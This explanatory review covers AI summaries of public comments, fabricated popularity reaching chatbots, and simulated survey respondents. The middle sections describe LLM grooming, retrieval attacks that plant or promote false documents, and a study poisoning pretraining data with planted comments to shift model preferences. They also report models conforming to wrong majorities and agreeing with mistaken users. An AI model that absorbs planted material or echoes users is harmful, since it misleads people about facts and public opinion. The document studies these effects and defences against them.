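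Some gap is probably unavoidable, since a short summary has less room for a view that few people hold. The averages also don't distinguish between mentioning every minority view briefly and omitting some completely. Omission is much worse for the people who hold those views, and it is what happened to the five in the car-ban example.

### Does the order of the comments matter?

A model may give less weight to some parts of a long list than to others. Zhu and colleagues gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent relationship between an opinion's place in the list and how well the summary represented it. Their abstract warns that summaries can depend on the order of the opinions, but this test doesn't support that warning.

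Order did matter in parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Standard measures of summary quality are poor at catching mistakes about who said what. In a made-up debate about doughnuts, one such measure scored a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions at 0.72 and an accurate paraphrase at 0.62.

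The researchers had a separate model read each summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared the reconstructions with the original speeches. If a summary left a speaker out, the model could not reconstruct that person's speech. Human annotators checked a sample of the reconstructions and found 96% accurate.

The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate least well. Two Claude models from Anthropic favoured early speakers, while two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed little bias of this kind. Early speakers may deserve some extra attention because they often set out the proposal, but that can't explain why other models favoured the last speakers.

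Repetition may be one reason the results differ. If 70 comments make the same point about clean air, it hardly matters which of them the model uses. But a member of parliament gives one speech under their own name, and the summary either includes that member or doesn't. By the same reasoning, the order of the comments should affect a request made by only five residents more than a popular one. Zhu and colleagues' averages over all opinions could hide such an effect.

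Summaries also represented speeches in languages with less text online, such as the smaller EU languages, less faithfully than speeches in English. Using the Parliament's official English translations didn't remove this gap. The Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because they left out less of what those parties had said. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, but only after a change in method led it to ignore fewer speakers.

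Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias, but splitting the task into steps reduced it. The model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the entries under each heading across speeches and wrote the final summary from these. The differences between parties and languages remained.

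### Deciding what people think before writing it down

In a stricter version of the same idea, a fixed rule decides what the summary should convey before the model writes it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on film reviews, where critics disagree openly. For about 40% of the films, critics held opposing views on at least one aspect.

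A language model first turned each review into a list of beliefs, such as "plot: positive" or "pacing: negative", covering seven aspects of a film. A program then measured how far each possible overall verdict disagreed with each review, combined these distances and chose the verdict with the smallest total. If several verdicts tied, it averaged them. Finally, a language model put the result into sentences.

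For comparison, the same models received all the reviews at once and combined them while writing. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it covered the critics' main and contested opinions.

| Model | Size, in billions of parameters | Combining while writing | Combining by rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 3.84 | 7.21 |
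| Qwen3 | 4 | 7.09 | 7.03 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 7.17 | 7.13 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, while the Qwen models and the much larger GPT-5 gained nothing. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did well without the rule and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't. The method is therefore most useful to an organisation that runs a small model on its own computers, or that can't test whether its model handles disagreement well. A language model gave these scores, and Zhu and colleagues found that such judges agree only weakly with people. But the researchers also read summaries for 50 films themselves and found the Llama models' summaries more complete and less dominated by the majority.

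The choice of rule affects whether minority views reach the summary. Suppose nine critics like the plot and one doesn't. A positive verdict contradicts one critic and a negative verdict contradicts nine, so a program that picks the verdict with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions will pick the positive one. If no constraints link the aspects, this amounts to a majority vote on each one, and the dissenting view is dropped before the model writes the summary. For public comments, it is safer to pass on the counts as well as the verdict.

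In the car-ban example, a model would first label each comment with its position and main reason, and a program would count the labels. The council could decide in advance that the summary must include every position with at least three supporters and say how many it has. The model would then write something like "Of 100 comments, 70 support the closure, mostly for cleaner air, and 25 oppose it, mostly because of deliveries to shops. Five ask for an exemption for disabled residents who can't use the bus." This is longer than the first summary but still only two sentences, and a program can check that it includes all three counts.

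Mistakes in labelling would also do less damage. If the model overlooked two of the five requests, the summary would undercount them, but the councillor would still learn about the exemption. If the exemption were missing from the list of themes, the count would include five comments that fitted no theme, and an official could read them in a couple of minutes.

The numbers cover only the comments, and far more or far fewer than 5% of the city's residents may need the exemption. A consultation also isn't a vote, so the council might reasonably grant the exemption because five people explained why they need it, even if the other 95 never mentioned it.

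## How fabricated popularity enters an AI model's answers

When a resident asks a chatbot "Do people here want the car ban?" without supplying any comments, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Fabricated support can reach the answer through the text the developer used to train the model, the pages and posts that a web search finds, or the like and share counts beside those posts. When a council gives a model a fixed set of comments instead, an official can at least check the set for fakes.

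For questions about current opinion, fabricated popularity probably reaches a chatbot's answers more through searches than through training. Training text is usually months old, so a model can't have learned anything from it about a ban that a council proposed last week. But text learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains it, whereas the chatbot's operator can block a fake site from its searches immediately.

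### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

LLM grooming means flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) learn it in training or find it in searches. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that look like news outlets. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, Axios also reports. The French agency Viginum exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024 (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). By 2025 the network was publishing 6.3 million articles a year, and it now has nearly 300 active sites (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, 2026).

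Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train AI models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would be about one page in 50,000.

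Developers filter what they take from the archive, so a model may never learn a page that is in it. DFRLab tested this by giving a large Meta model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost all of the wording of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether models learn those.

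The evidence that ordinary state media influences models' answers is stronger. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to show that government control of the media affects models' output through their training data. In two audits, they found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, who worked on the article, later found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases more often than those originally tested. State media can also make up a large part of the available training text in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of web data as high as 17.8% for Uyghur.

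Planted comments are closer to the car ban case. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that comments posted automatically across the web could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a typical training set, nearly twice Wikipedia's share. They simulated this without posting on real sites. When they trained small models on text that included planted comments favouring one company over a competitor, the models' preference for that company rose by up to about 20 percentage points. Further training to follow instructions, a standard step in making a chatbot, cut the effect to about 3 points or less in the two largest models. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to commercial chatbots.

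### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that audit for not publishing its full list of questions, using obscure questions, and counting some answers as repeating a false claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. The article's own test of four chatbots found a much lower rate.

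Other audits differed in the questions they used and the models they tested. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five models 6,000 questions drawn from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine. Marchl and colleagues at NewsGuard tested only Claude. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

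| Audit | Answers | Questions | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% on the narratives, lower on ordinary news |
| Marchl and colleagues | 20 | Recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods, asked as a typical user might | 15% |
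| GDI | 128 from each of two models | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

The choice of questions seems to explain most of this spread. A chatbot can correct a false claim if its search finds articles on the topic from reliable outlets. When those outlets haven't covered the topic, which researchers call a data void, the search may find only the sites that spread the claim. In the test of 416 answers, 34 cited Pravda sites, almost all in response to questions about obscure claims. Only four of the 34 used the site to support the claim.

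Marchl and colleagues concluded that Claude had become more vulnerable, but their sample was small. Their 15% is three answers out of 20, so one more or one fewer would change it by 5 percentage points.

The language of a question can affect which sources an AI model cites more than a covert campaign does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. The share didn't rise before the election, and the answers were generally factual.

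A question about local opinion is probably closer to a data void than a question about the war in Ukraine is. If nobody has polled the city on its car ban, a few dozen posts and a campaign group's website could be most of what a search finds. These audits measured whether chatbots repeat false claims, though, not how they estimate public support.

An Armenian case comes closer to fabricated support. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, and reported the results in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*. Eleven of the 24 answers were yes. But the main example in one of those answers was a different musician, Serj Tankian, so the videos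 may not have caused the errors. The journalists also had no answers from before the videos appeared for comparison.

### Posts as evidence

Chatbots that search social media can present a few posts as evidence for a claim. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a story that a Russian influence operation had invented. The Decoder reported that six repeated the story as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts as its sources. Grok similarly relied on an AI-generated picture on X for its supposed count of a London crowd.

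A chatbot also reads only a small part of what people have posted, which can make fakes more influential. In the earlier example, 200 fake accounts raised measured support for the car ban to 50%, although only 40% of the 1,000 real residents were in favour. Suppose each account posts once and the chatbot reads only the 20 posts with the most likes, including ten fake posts that rank there because of bought likes. If the other ten split as the residents do, 14 of the 20 are in favour, or 70%. The contamination rate among the posts the chatbot reads can therefore be much higher than the rate on the platform.

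The same applies to web pages. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that add documents to the collection an AI system searches, or make false documents rank higher. These attacks can change an answer's viewpoint as well as its facts. Lawfare describes how a claim that fringe outlets repeat often enough can end up in AI summaries. Ten sites that copy one article provide no more evidence than the original, but a model has to detect the copying to discount it.

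### How many people agree, and who they are

Conformity experiments test how models respond when a prompt reports what others think. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. The prompt described these others as friends, experts or other language models, and their answer was wrong about half the time.

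Larger groups had more influence, but how the group was labeled mattered more. On questions about a short text, the models followed nine wrong experts 37% of the time and nine wrong language models 16% of the time. The rate for friends was close to the rate for language models. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any group, so the nine experts added about 25 points to the error rate and the nine language models about 5. On moral questions, where the models made more mistakes to begin with, they followed the experts 64% of the time and the language models 39% of the time.

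By this measure, one fake expert panel could influence an answer more than many fake residents. But the experiment asked about facts in a text, and a friend's opinion is weak evidence about those. A resident's opinion is direct evidence of what residents think, so a model could reasonably give residents much more weight when the question is about public opinion. The experiment also gave models only the number of people who agreed, so it didn't test whether they discount copied opinions.

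Models can follow a majority even when no answer is correct. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigned the model a preference for one fruit and described the other participants as preferring the alternative. Four of the six models switched more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. Making the vote public adds no information about the fruit, so models seem to have reasons for following others besides treating them as a source of information.

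The user's own opinion may add to the effect of fake posts. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, across 15 models, those more likely to agree with a mistaken user were also more likely to agree with a mistaken majority. If someone asks a chatbot "Why does everyone support the car ban?" and it finds a page of fake posts, the user's opinion and the posts may therefore both influence the answer.

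### Music Lab with language models

Popularity counts can influence models even when the models see no posts or arguments. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models in place of people. They used an AI music generator to create 48 new songs and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. They ran each model as thousands of agents, each with an invented background and taste in music, which took turns:

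1. The agent saw all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs.
3. It recommended as many of the four as it liked, or none.
4. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

Each model had one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, songs appeared in random order with the counts beside their titles. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, the counts also appeared, but the most recommended songs came first.

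The researchers measured herding by comparing each song's share of the recommendations in an influenced world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

which adds up the term for every song and is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. With two songs that would each get half of the recommendations independently, a world where one gets 80% has a divergence of 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4) = 0.19.

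On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in the original experiment when influence was weak, and about four times as much when it was strong. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to songs instead of reading lyrics, chose how many to try, and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the models all had the same task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, herded much less than the others. On average, the other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability test also tended to herd less, so newer models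 may be less susceptible, at least on simple tasks like this one.

Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents (4% of a world's agents) predicted a song's later share better than its share in the independent world did, for all 13 models. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half. It did not do so consistently in the models' worlds.

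In the artificial Weibo that Peng and colleagues built, the influence of like and reshare counts varied with context.

A model that resists herding could still misjudge public opinion. It can ignore popularity counts and judge the lyrics when someone asks which song is best, but the counts are the best evidence available when someone asks which song people like most. A model that sensibly uses them to answer that second question will be wrong if they are fake.

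### The step that remains an inference

These studies measured chatbots citing and repeating planted claims, small models changing their preferences after training on planted comments, and models following genuine counts when recommending songs. None measured a bot campaign changing an AI estimate of public opinion. Fake posts or likes could plausibly also change an estimate of support for a car ban, especially where a search finds no poll, but this is an inference, and the results give little idea of how large the change would be.

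A direct test seems feasible without deceiving anyone. Researchers could build a closed collection of posts and pages on issues with recent polls, add fake support for one side on half of the issues, and ask a chatbot that can search only that collection to estimate public opinion. The difference between its errors on the altered and unaltered issues would measure the effect of the fake support.

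### Defences and their costs

A chatbot can group near-identical posts and count each group once. If it finds 24 posts for a ban and 16 against, and 18 of those in favour have the same text, grouping leaves 7 in favour and 16 against. Measured support falls from 60% to 30%. This is an improvement if one operator posted all 18. But if 18 residents each posted a campaign's text because they agreed with it, grouping removes 17 real supporters. Grouping also misses fake posts that a language model has reworded. Giving both percentages would make the answer longer but show how much the estimate depends on the repeated text.

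Weighting by source gives some sites more influence than others and can exclude some sites. GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites linked to hostile states. Someone has to maintain such a list, and sites missing from it still get through. In the Latvian audit, blocking the whole Pravda network would have removed just 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources.

Developers can also filter text before training. TildeOpen's developers excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic, partly because most of it is produced under Russian law. As a result, the model probably also learned less about what Russian speakers think about the filtered topics.

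Favouring established outlets has another drawback for questions about public opinion, because most residents never appear in them. It may also fail to keep out fabricated popularity, since journalists use posts and online metrics as signs of public opinion.

Citing a poll instead of posts avoids most of these problems, provided that the poll used a probability sample and asked about the same proposal. The chatbot should give the poll's date and question wording, since opinion may have changed and a poll on "less traffic" isn't a poll on a ban. The main drawback is that many questions, particularly local ones, have no suitable poll. The chatbot should then say that nobody has measured support for the ban, and perhaps summarize the arguments people make online. Users may find this less satisfying than a percentage, and they can easily ask another chatbot for one.

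## How language models simulate survey respondents

A city with no poll on its car ban can simulate one by having a language model answer as each of a thousand invented residents. The description of each resident is called a persona. The result depends on where the personas come from and how the operator asks for the answers.

### From a census record to a percentage

The polling company Verasight published the full recipe for a simulated poll of the United States. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe five steps:

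1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the anonymised records of the American Community Survey, a very large government survey.
2. Add facts about each person's local area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020.
3. Predict what the records lack, such as party, ideology and past vote, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews.
4. Put all this in a prompt and ask the language model how likely the person is to choose each answer.
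5. Weight the personas so that they match the population on traits such as age, race and party, then add up the results.

Suppose the city follows the same steps, and one of the records belongs to a 58-year-old woman who owns a shop and left school at 18. The record doesn't show how she votes. A statistical model gives someone like her a 60% chance of voting conservative, so the program draws her vote at random with those odds and gets conservative. The prompt then lists her traits as if she had given them in an earlier interview, followed by a question about whether she would support or oppose closing the city centre to cars. The language model returns 20% support, 70% oppose and 10% don't know.

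If people of her age and education make up 12% of the city's adults but only 10% of the personas, she gets a weight of 1.2. She therefore adds 0.24 to the total for support, 0.84 to the total against and 0.12 to the don't knows. Dividing each total by the sum of all the weights gives the published percentages.

The wording of the prompt can partly determine the result. Verasight told the model in its prompt that "don't know" should get 18–35% on policy questions that few people have thought about, so a "don't know" share in that range comes largely from that instruction. Adding current news to the prompts also backfired on most questions, because the personas' answers converged on the national mood described in the news summary.

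Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single answer preserves disagreement among similar respondents. If the city has 100 personas like the shopkeeper, the model may estimate that 70 would oppose the ban, but all 100 will oppose it if the model gives each one its most likely answer.

Most researchers ask one question at a time and clear the model's memory in between. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compared this with asking 27 questions in a single prompt, using personas based on 2,012 people in Singapore. The single prompt cost half as much, took 3 seconds per persona instead of 20, and gave results at least as close to the human ones.

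### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method as "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the traits of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions. For each description, they measured how likely GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was to complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

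A model learns from text by people who write online, and they aren't a representative sample of anyone. Argyle and colleagues' solution was to take the mix of personas from a representative survey and only the answers from the model:

estimated support = sum over all descriptions of (share of the population with that description × the model's probability of support given that description).

Suppose 60% of the city's adults drive, and the model estimates support for the ban at 20% among drivers and 70% among everyone else. The overall estimate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. If only 30% of the people who write online about the city were drivers, a model that copied their mix would give 55%. The method corrects the mix of drivers and non-drivers, but not any errors in the model's estimates for each group.

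Whether the model has them right is a matter of what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity. This is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real human groups. They suggest four criteria:

- Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer a persona's main traits from its answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the prompt.
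- The answers show the same relationships between opinions, traits and behaviour as human data.

When GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, human judges thought a person had written 61% of its lists, compared with 62% of the lists people had actually written. It estimated Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 at 43%, compared with 48% in the human sample. But the descriptions of respondents given to GPT-3 included party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. For independents who leaned towards neither party, GPT-3 matched the real vote only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a coin toss.

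A model can meet all four criteria and still give a wrong percentage. A simulated shopkeeper who worries about deliveries sounds realistic whether 50% or 90% of real shopkeepers oppose the ban. A model can also reproduce the relationships between traits and opinions correctly while overestimating support by 10 points in every group.

Researchers also have to test the fidelity of simulated answers separately for each model and topic, and they need human answers to do it. Argyle and colleagues suggest using simulations to try out question wordings and choose hypotheses before a real survey, which requires less accuracy than replacing the survey.

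### Asking for the percentages directly

The operator can skip the personas and ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4o mini and a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They paired 84 policy questions with 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 pairs, they asked the model to answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately asked it for the group's percentages.

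In 77% of the combinations, asking the model for the percentages came closer to the human answers than asking it to answer as an individual. When it answered as an individual, it often gave the same reply all 20 times, so its answers didn't show the real disagreement within the group. This mattered less when the group was almost unanimous, and individual answers were sometimes more accurate in those cases.

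The comparison somewhat favours the direct method because all 20 individual answers came from the same three-trait description, whereas a normal simulated poll varies age, income, education and other traits. With only 20 answers, chance alone can also move a percentage by about 11 points. But *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that panels of 16 personas didn't consistently beat a direct estimate, so detailed personas may add little when the aim is a single percentage.

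Personas are still useful because an operator can ask a simulated shopkeeper a follow-up question, or show her an argument and ask again. Direct percentages also don't show whether the people who oppose the car ban are the same ones who oppose higher parking fees.

Verasight combined the two methods. It asked the model for a national percentage, then shifted all the personas' probabilities until their overall result was halfway to that figure. If the personas gave 50% support and the direct estimate was 40%, the combined estimate would be 45%. This helped on difficult questions, especially those about recent events.

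### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person. Verasight uses the term more loosely, for personas that combine a census record with predicted opinions. In an earlier project, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews of about two hours each. The twins predicted these people's answers to a standard American survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

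In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's past answers instead of interviews. The participants had answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. Each twin's prompt contained all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins.

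The extra detail helped the model tell people apart. The twins' answers correlated more strongly with their human counterparts' answers than those of personas based on 14 demographic traits did, although the average correlation was still only about 0.2. The twins' answers were no better for estimating the whole group's average answer.

These two results are compatible because twins can rank people correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose three residents rate the car ban 1, 3 and 5 out of 7, for an average of 3. Demographic personas might give 4, 4 and 4, while twins give 3, 4 and 5. The twins put the residents in the right order, but both sets average 4. The twins could help someone find residents who might change their minds, but here they estimate the city's overall view no better than the personas do.

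A shorter summary of each person, about a tenth as long, worked about as well as the full record.

### Fine-tuning and transfer

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case real survey answers. One method trains the model to match the percentages from past surveys. If 40% of a group said yes to a question, the training moves the model's probability of "yes" for that group towards 40%. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the survey percentages, the same measure that Hashemi and colleagues used for herding. The model therefore learns how divided people are as well as which answer is most common.

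Fine-tuning a model on survey data works best if the new question resembles those it was trained on. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's panel. When they used it to estimate how many calories Americans eat in a day, its error was 181% of the true figure, about twice that of the same approach without fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model for questions about events after its training, an operator would need new survey data, which removes much of the reason for simulating a survey.

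Transfer means using answers to some questions to predict answers to others. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 of a person's answers from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 more. Despite the title, all the questions came from the same survey. The best model predicted 52% of the answers exactly, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer and 58% for a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents. The language models did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, getting 23% right compared with the statistical model's 56%. That question matters greatly in Taiwan and has no close equivalent elsewhere, which suggests that a model may also miss local aspects of a dispute over a car ban.

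Bang and colleagues tested whether models can use one survey's results to predict another's, giving them published percentages instead of one person's answers. They expressed a model's accuracy as the size of the random sample of people that would have the same average squared error. On 206 questions from a weekly American poll, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 30 people with no real results in its prompt. The equivalent sample rose to 31 with other pollsters' results from the same week, 33 with the same pollster's results from the week before, and 54 with results from other questions in the same survey.

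Some of that last gain may come from predicting the survey's sampling error. If a survey happened to reach too many opponents of the government, its results are all skewed toward their views, and a model that has seen half of the results can predict the skew in the other half. The model then matches the survey better without being closer to public opinion.

### Why more simulated people don't help

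The error in a simulated poll has two parts. The first is a bias that the personas share, because the same model answers for all of them. If its training text exaggerates how much shopkeepers hate car bans, every simulated shopkeeper inherits the exaggeration. The rest is sampling noise, which depends on which personas and answers the program happened to draw. They combine as

average squared error = bias² + noise².

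Adding personas reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose the bias is 6 points, opinion is evenly split and each persona gives a single answer. With 500 personas, the noise is 2.2 points and the total error is √(6² + 2.2²) = 6.4 points. With 5,000, the noise falls to 0.7 points and the total error to 6.04, and even with a million personas the total error would still be 6 points.

Verasight found almost exactly this pattern. When it increased its personas from 500 to 5,000, its average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The usual margin-of-error formula, which covers only noise, would give about ±1.4 points for 5,000 simulated people. Publishing that figure would be badly misleading, for the same reason that the 0.1-point margin for a million posts would be.

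Some of the bias comes from the personas. Verasight's predictions of traits such as party and past vote missed the real distributions by 3.6 points on average. Morris and colleagues subtract this from the total error of 6.6 points and attribute the remaining 3 to the language model. The split is rough because the 3.6 and 6.6 figures come from different questions and errors don't simply add up.

Using several models doesn't remove the bias either, because different models make similar mistakes. Bang and colleagues compared 16 models on 961 older survey questions. If the models' errors had been unrelated, combining them would have been as informative as surveying 207 people. In fact, it was only as informative as surveying 25, compared with 23 for the best single model. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between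 two chatbots about the car ban would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

A small survey of real people can measure the bias, and the operator can then subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average prediction for many people + average of (human answer − prediction) for the few who were surveyed.

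Suppose the city has records of 100,000 adults, and the model predicts that on average 51% of them support the ban. The city also surveys 400 randomly chosen residents, of whom 43% support it. The model's average prediction for those 400 people is 54%. It overestimated support among them by 11 points, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 adults is 51 − 11 = 40%.

The city shouldn't simply publish the survey's 43%, because the 400 residents are, according to the model, 3 points more supportive than the city as a whole. The sample may have included too few drivers. The method subtracts those 3 points. The model's 11-point bias cancels out because it affects both averages.

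How much precision this adds depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple approximation for a large set of records and well-scaled predictions:

effective sample size = *n*/(1 − *R*²),

where *n* is the number of people surveyed and *R*² is the share of the variation in their answers that the predictions explain. With an *R*² of 0.10, the 400 interviews are as precise as 444 would be without the model. An *R*² of 0.40 would make them worth 667.

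The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The survey and the records have to represent the same population, after weighting if necessary, and describe people in the same way. If the records include commuters from outside the city and the survey doesn't, the two averages no longer cancel.
- The operator can't train the model on the answers used for the correction. A model that had memorised all 400 answers would show no error on them, so the correction would be zero and the bias would remain.
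- The survey has to be large enough for the average difference to be reliable, including within any subgroup that the operator wants to report.

The method also treats the human answers as the truth. If supporters of the ban were more willing to respond than opponents, or if some of the 400 were bogus respondents or AI agents, the correction would carry the survey's error into the final estimate.

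### What the correction gains in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on one question about diet and two about opinions, with 100 human answers for each correction. They also added a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

estimate = λ × average prediction for many people + average of (human answer − λ × prediction) for the few.

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The best value depends on how strongly real answers follow the predictions. If people whom the model rates 10 points more supportive are really only 3 points more supportive on average, λ should be about 0.3. In the car-ban example, the city would subtract 0.9 points instead of 3 and report 42.1%.

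The table shows how far the estimates were from the full human results, as a percentage of the true figure and averaged over the three questions. The last column gives the largest gain in effective sample size on any one question.

| How the model made its predictions | Error without correction | Error with correction and the best λ | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's earlier answers | 35% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
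| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Demographic description only | 56% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Description plus a summary of past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the large fall in error came from the 100 human answers. A simple average of those answers, without the model, would also have been free of the model's bias. The gain in effective sample size is a fairer measure of what the model added. It averaged between about 1% and 7%, so combining the model with 100 human answers was as precise as using 101 to 107 human answers alone, or 114 in the best case. The best λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied little on the model. With λ fixed at 1, the plain formula was less precise than using the human answers alone.

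Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains on 83 questions about opinions and health, using records of more than 3 million people. The best language models added less than 3% to the effective sample size on average. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys added 7.5% for opinions and 12% for health. But these statistical models need past answers to the same question, which a city asking about its first car ban doesn't have. On a question about people's own health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

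An operator with some human answers has to decide how to divide them between fine-tuning the model and making the correction, since the same answers can't be used for both. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

### Using an overall result to correct a subgroup

A poll may be large enough to measure support across a city accurately but include only a handful of shopkeepers. Suppose the model estimates support at 50% in the city and 30% among shopkeepers, and the poll finds 40% in the city. If the model's estimate for shopkeepers is also 10 points too high, their actual support is about 20%.

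Bang and colleagues tested this on 20 groups of Americans. Claude Fable 5.2's own estimates for a group were as accurate as surveying 27 people from that group. Using the overall result for every group was equivalent to surveying 15 people. Combining the two as in the shopkeeper example was equivalent to surveying 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt and letting the model estimate each group was equivalent to surveying 163. Adding the overall result improved the estimates much more than adding personas or models did, and it requires only one good poll result.

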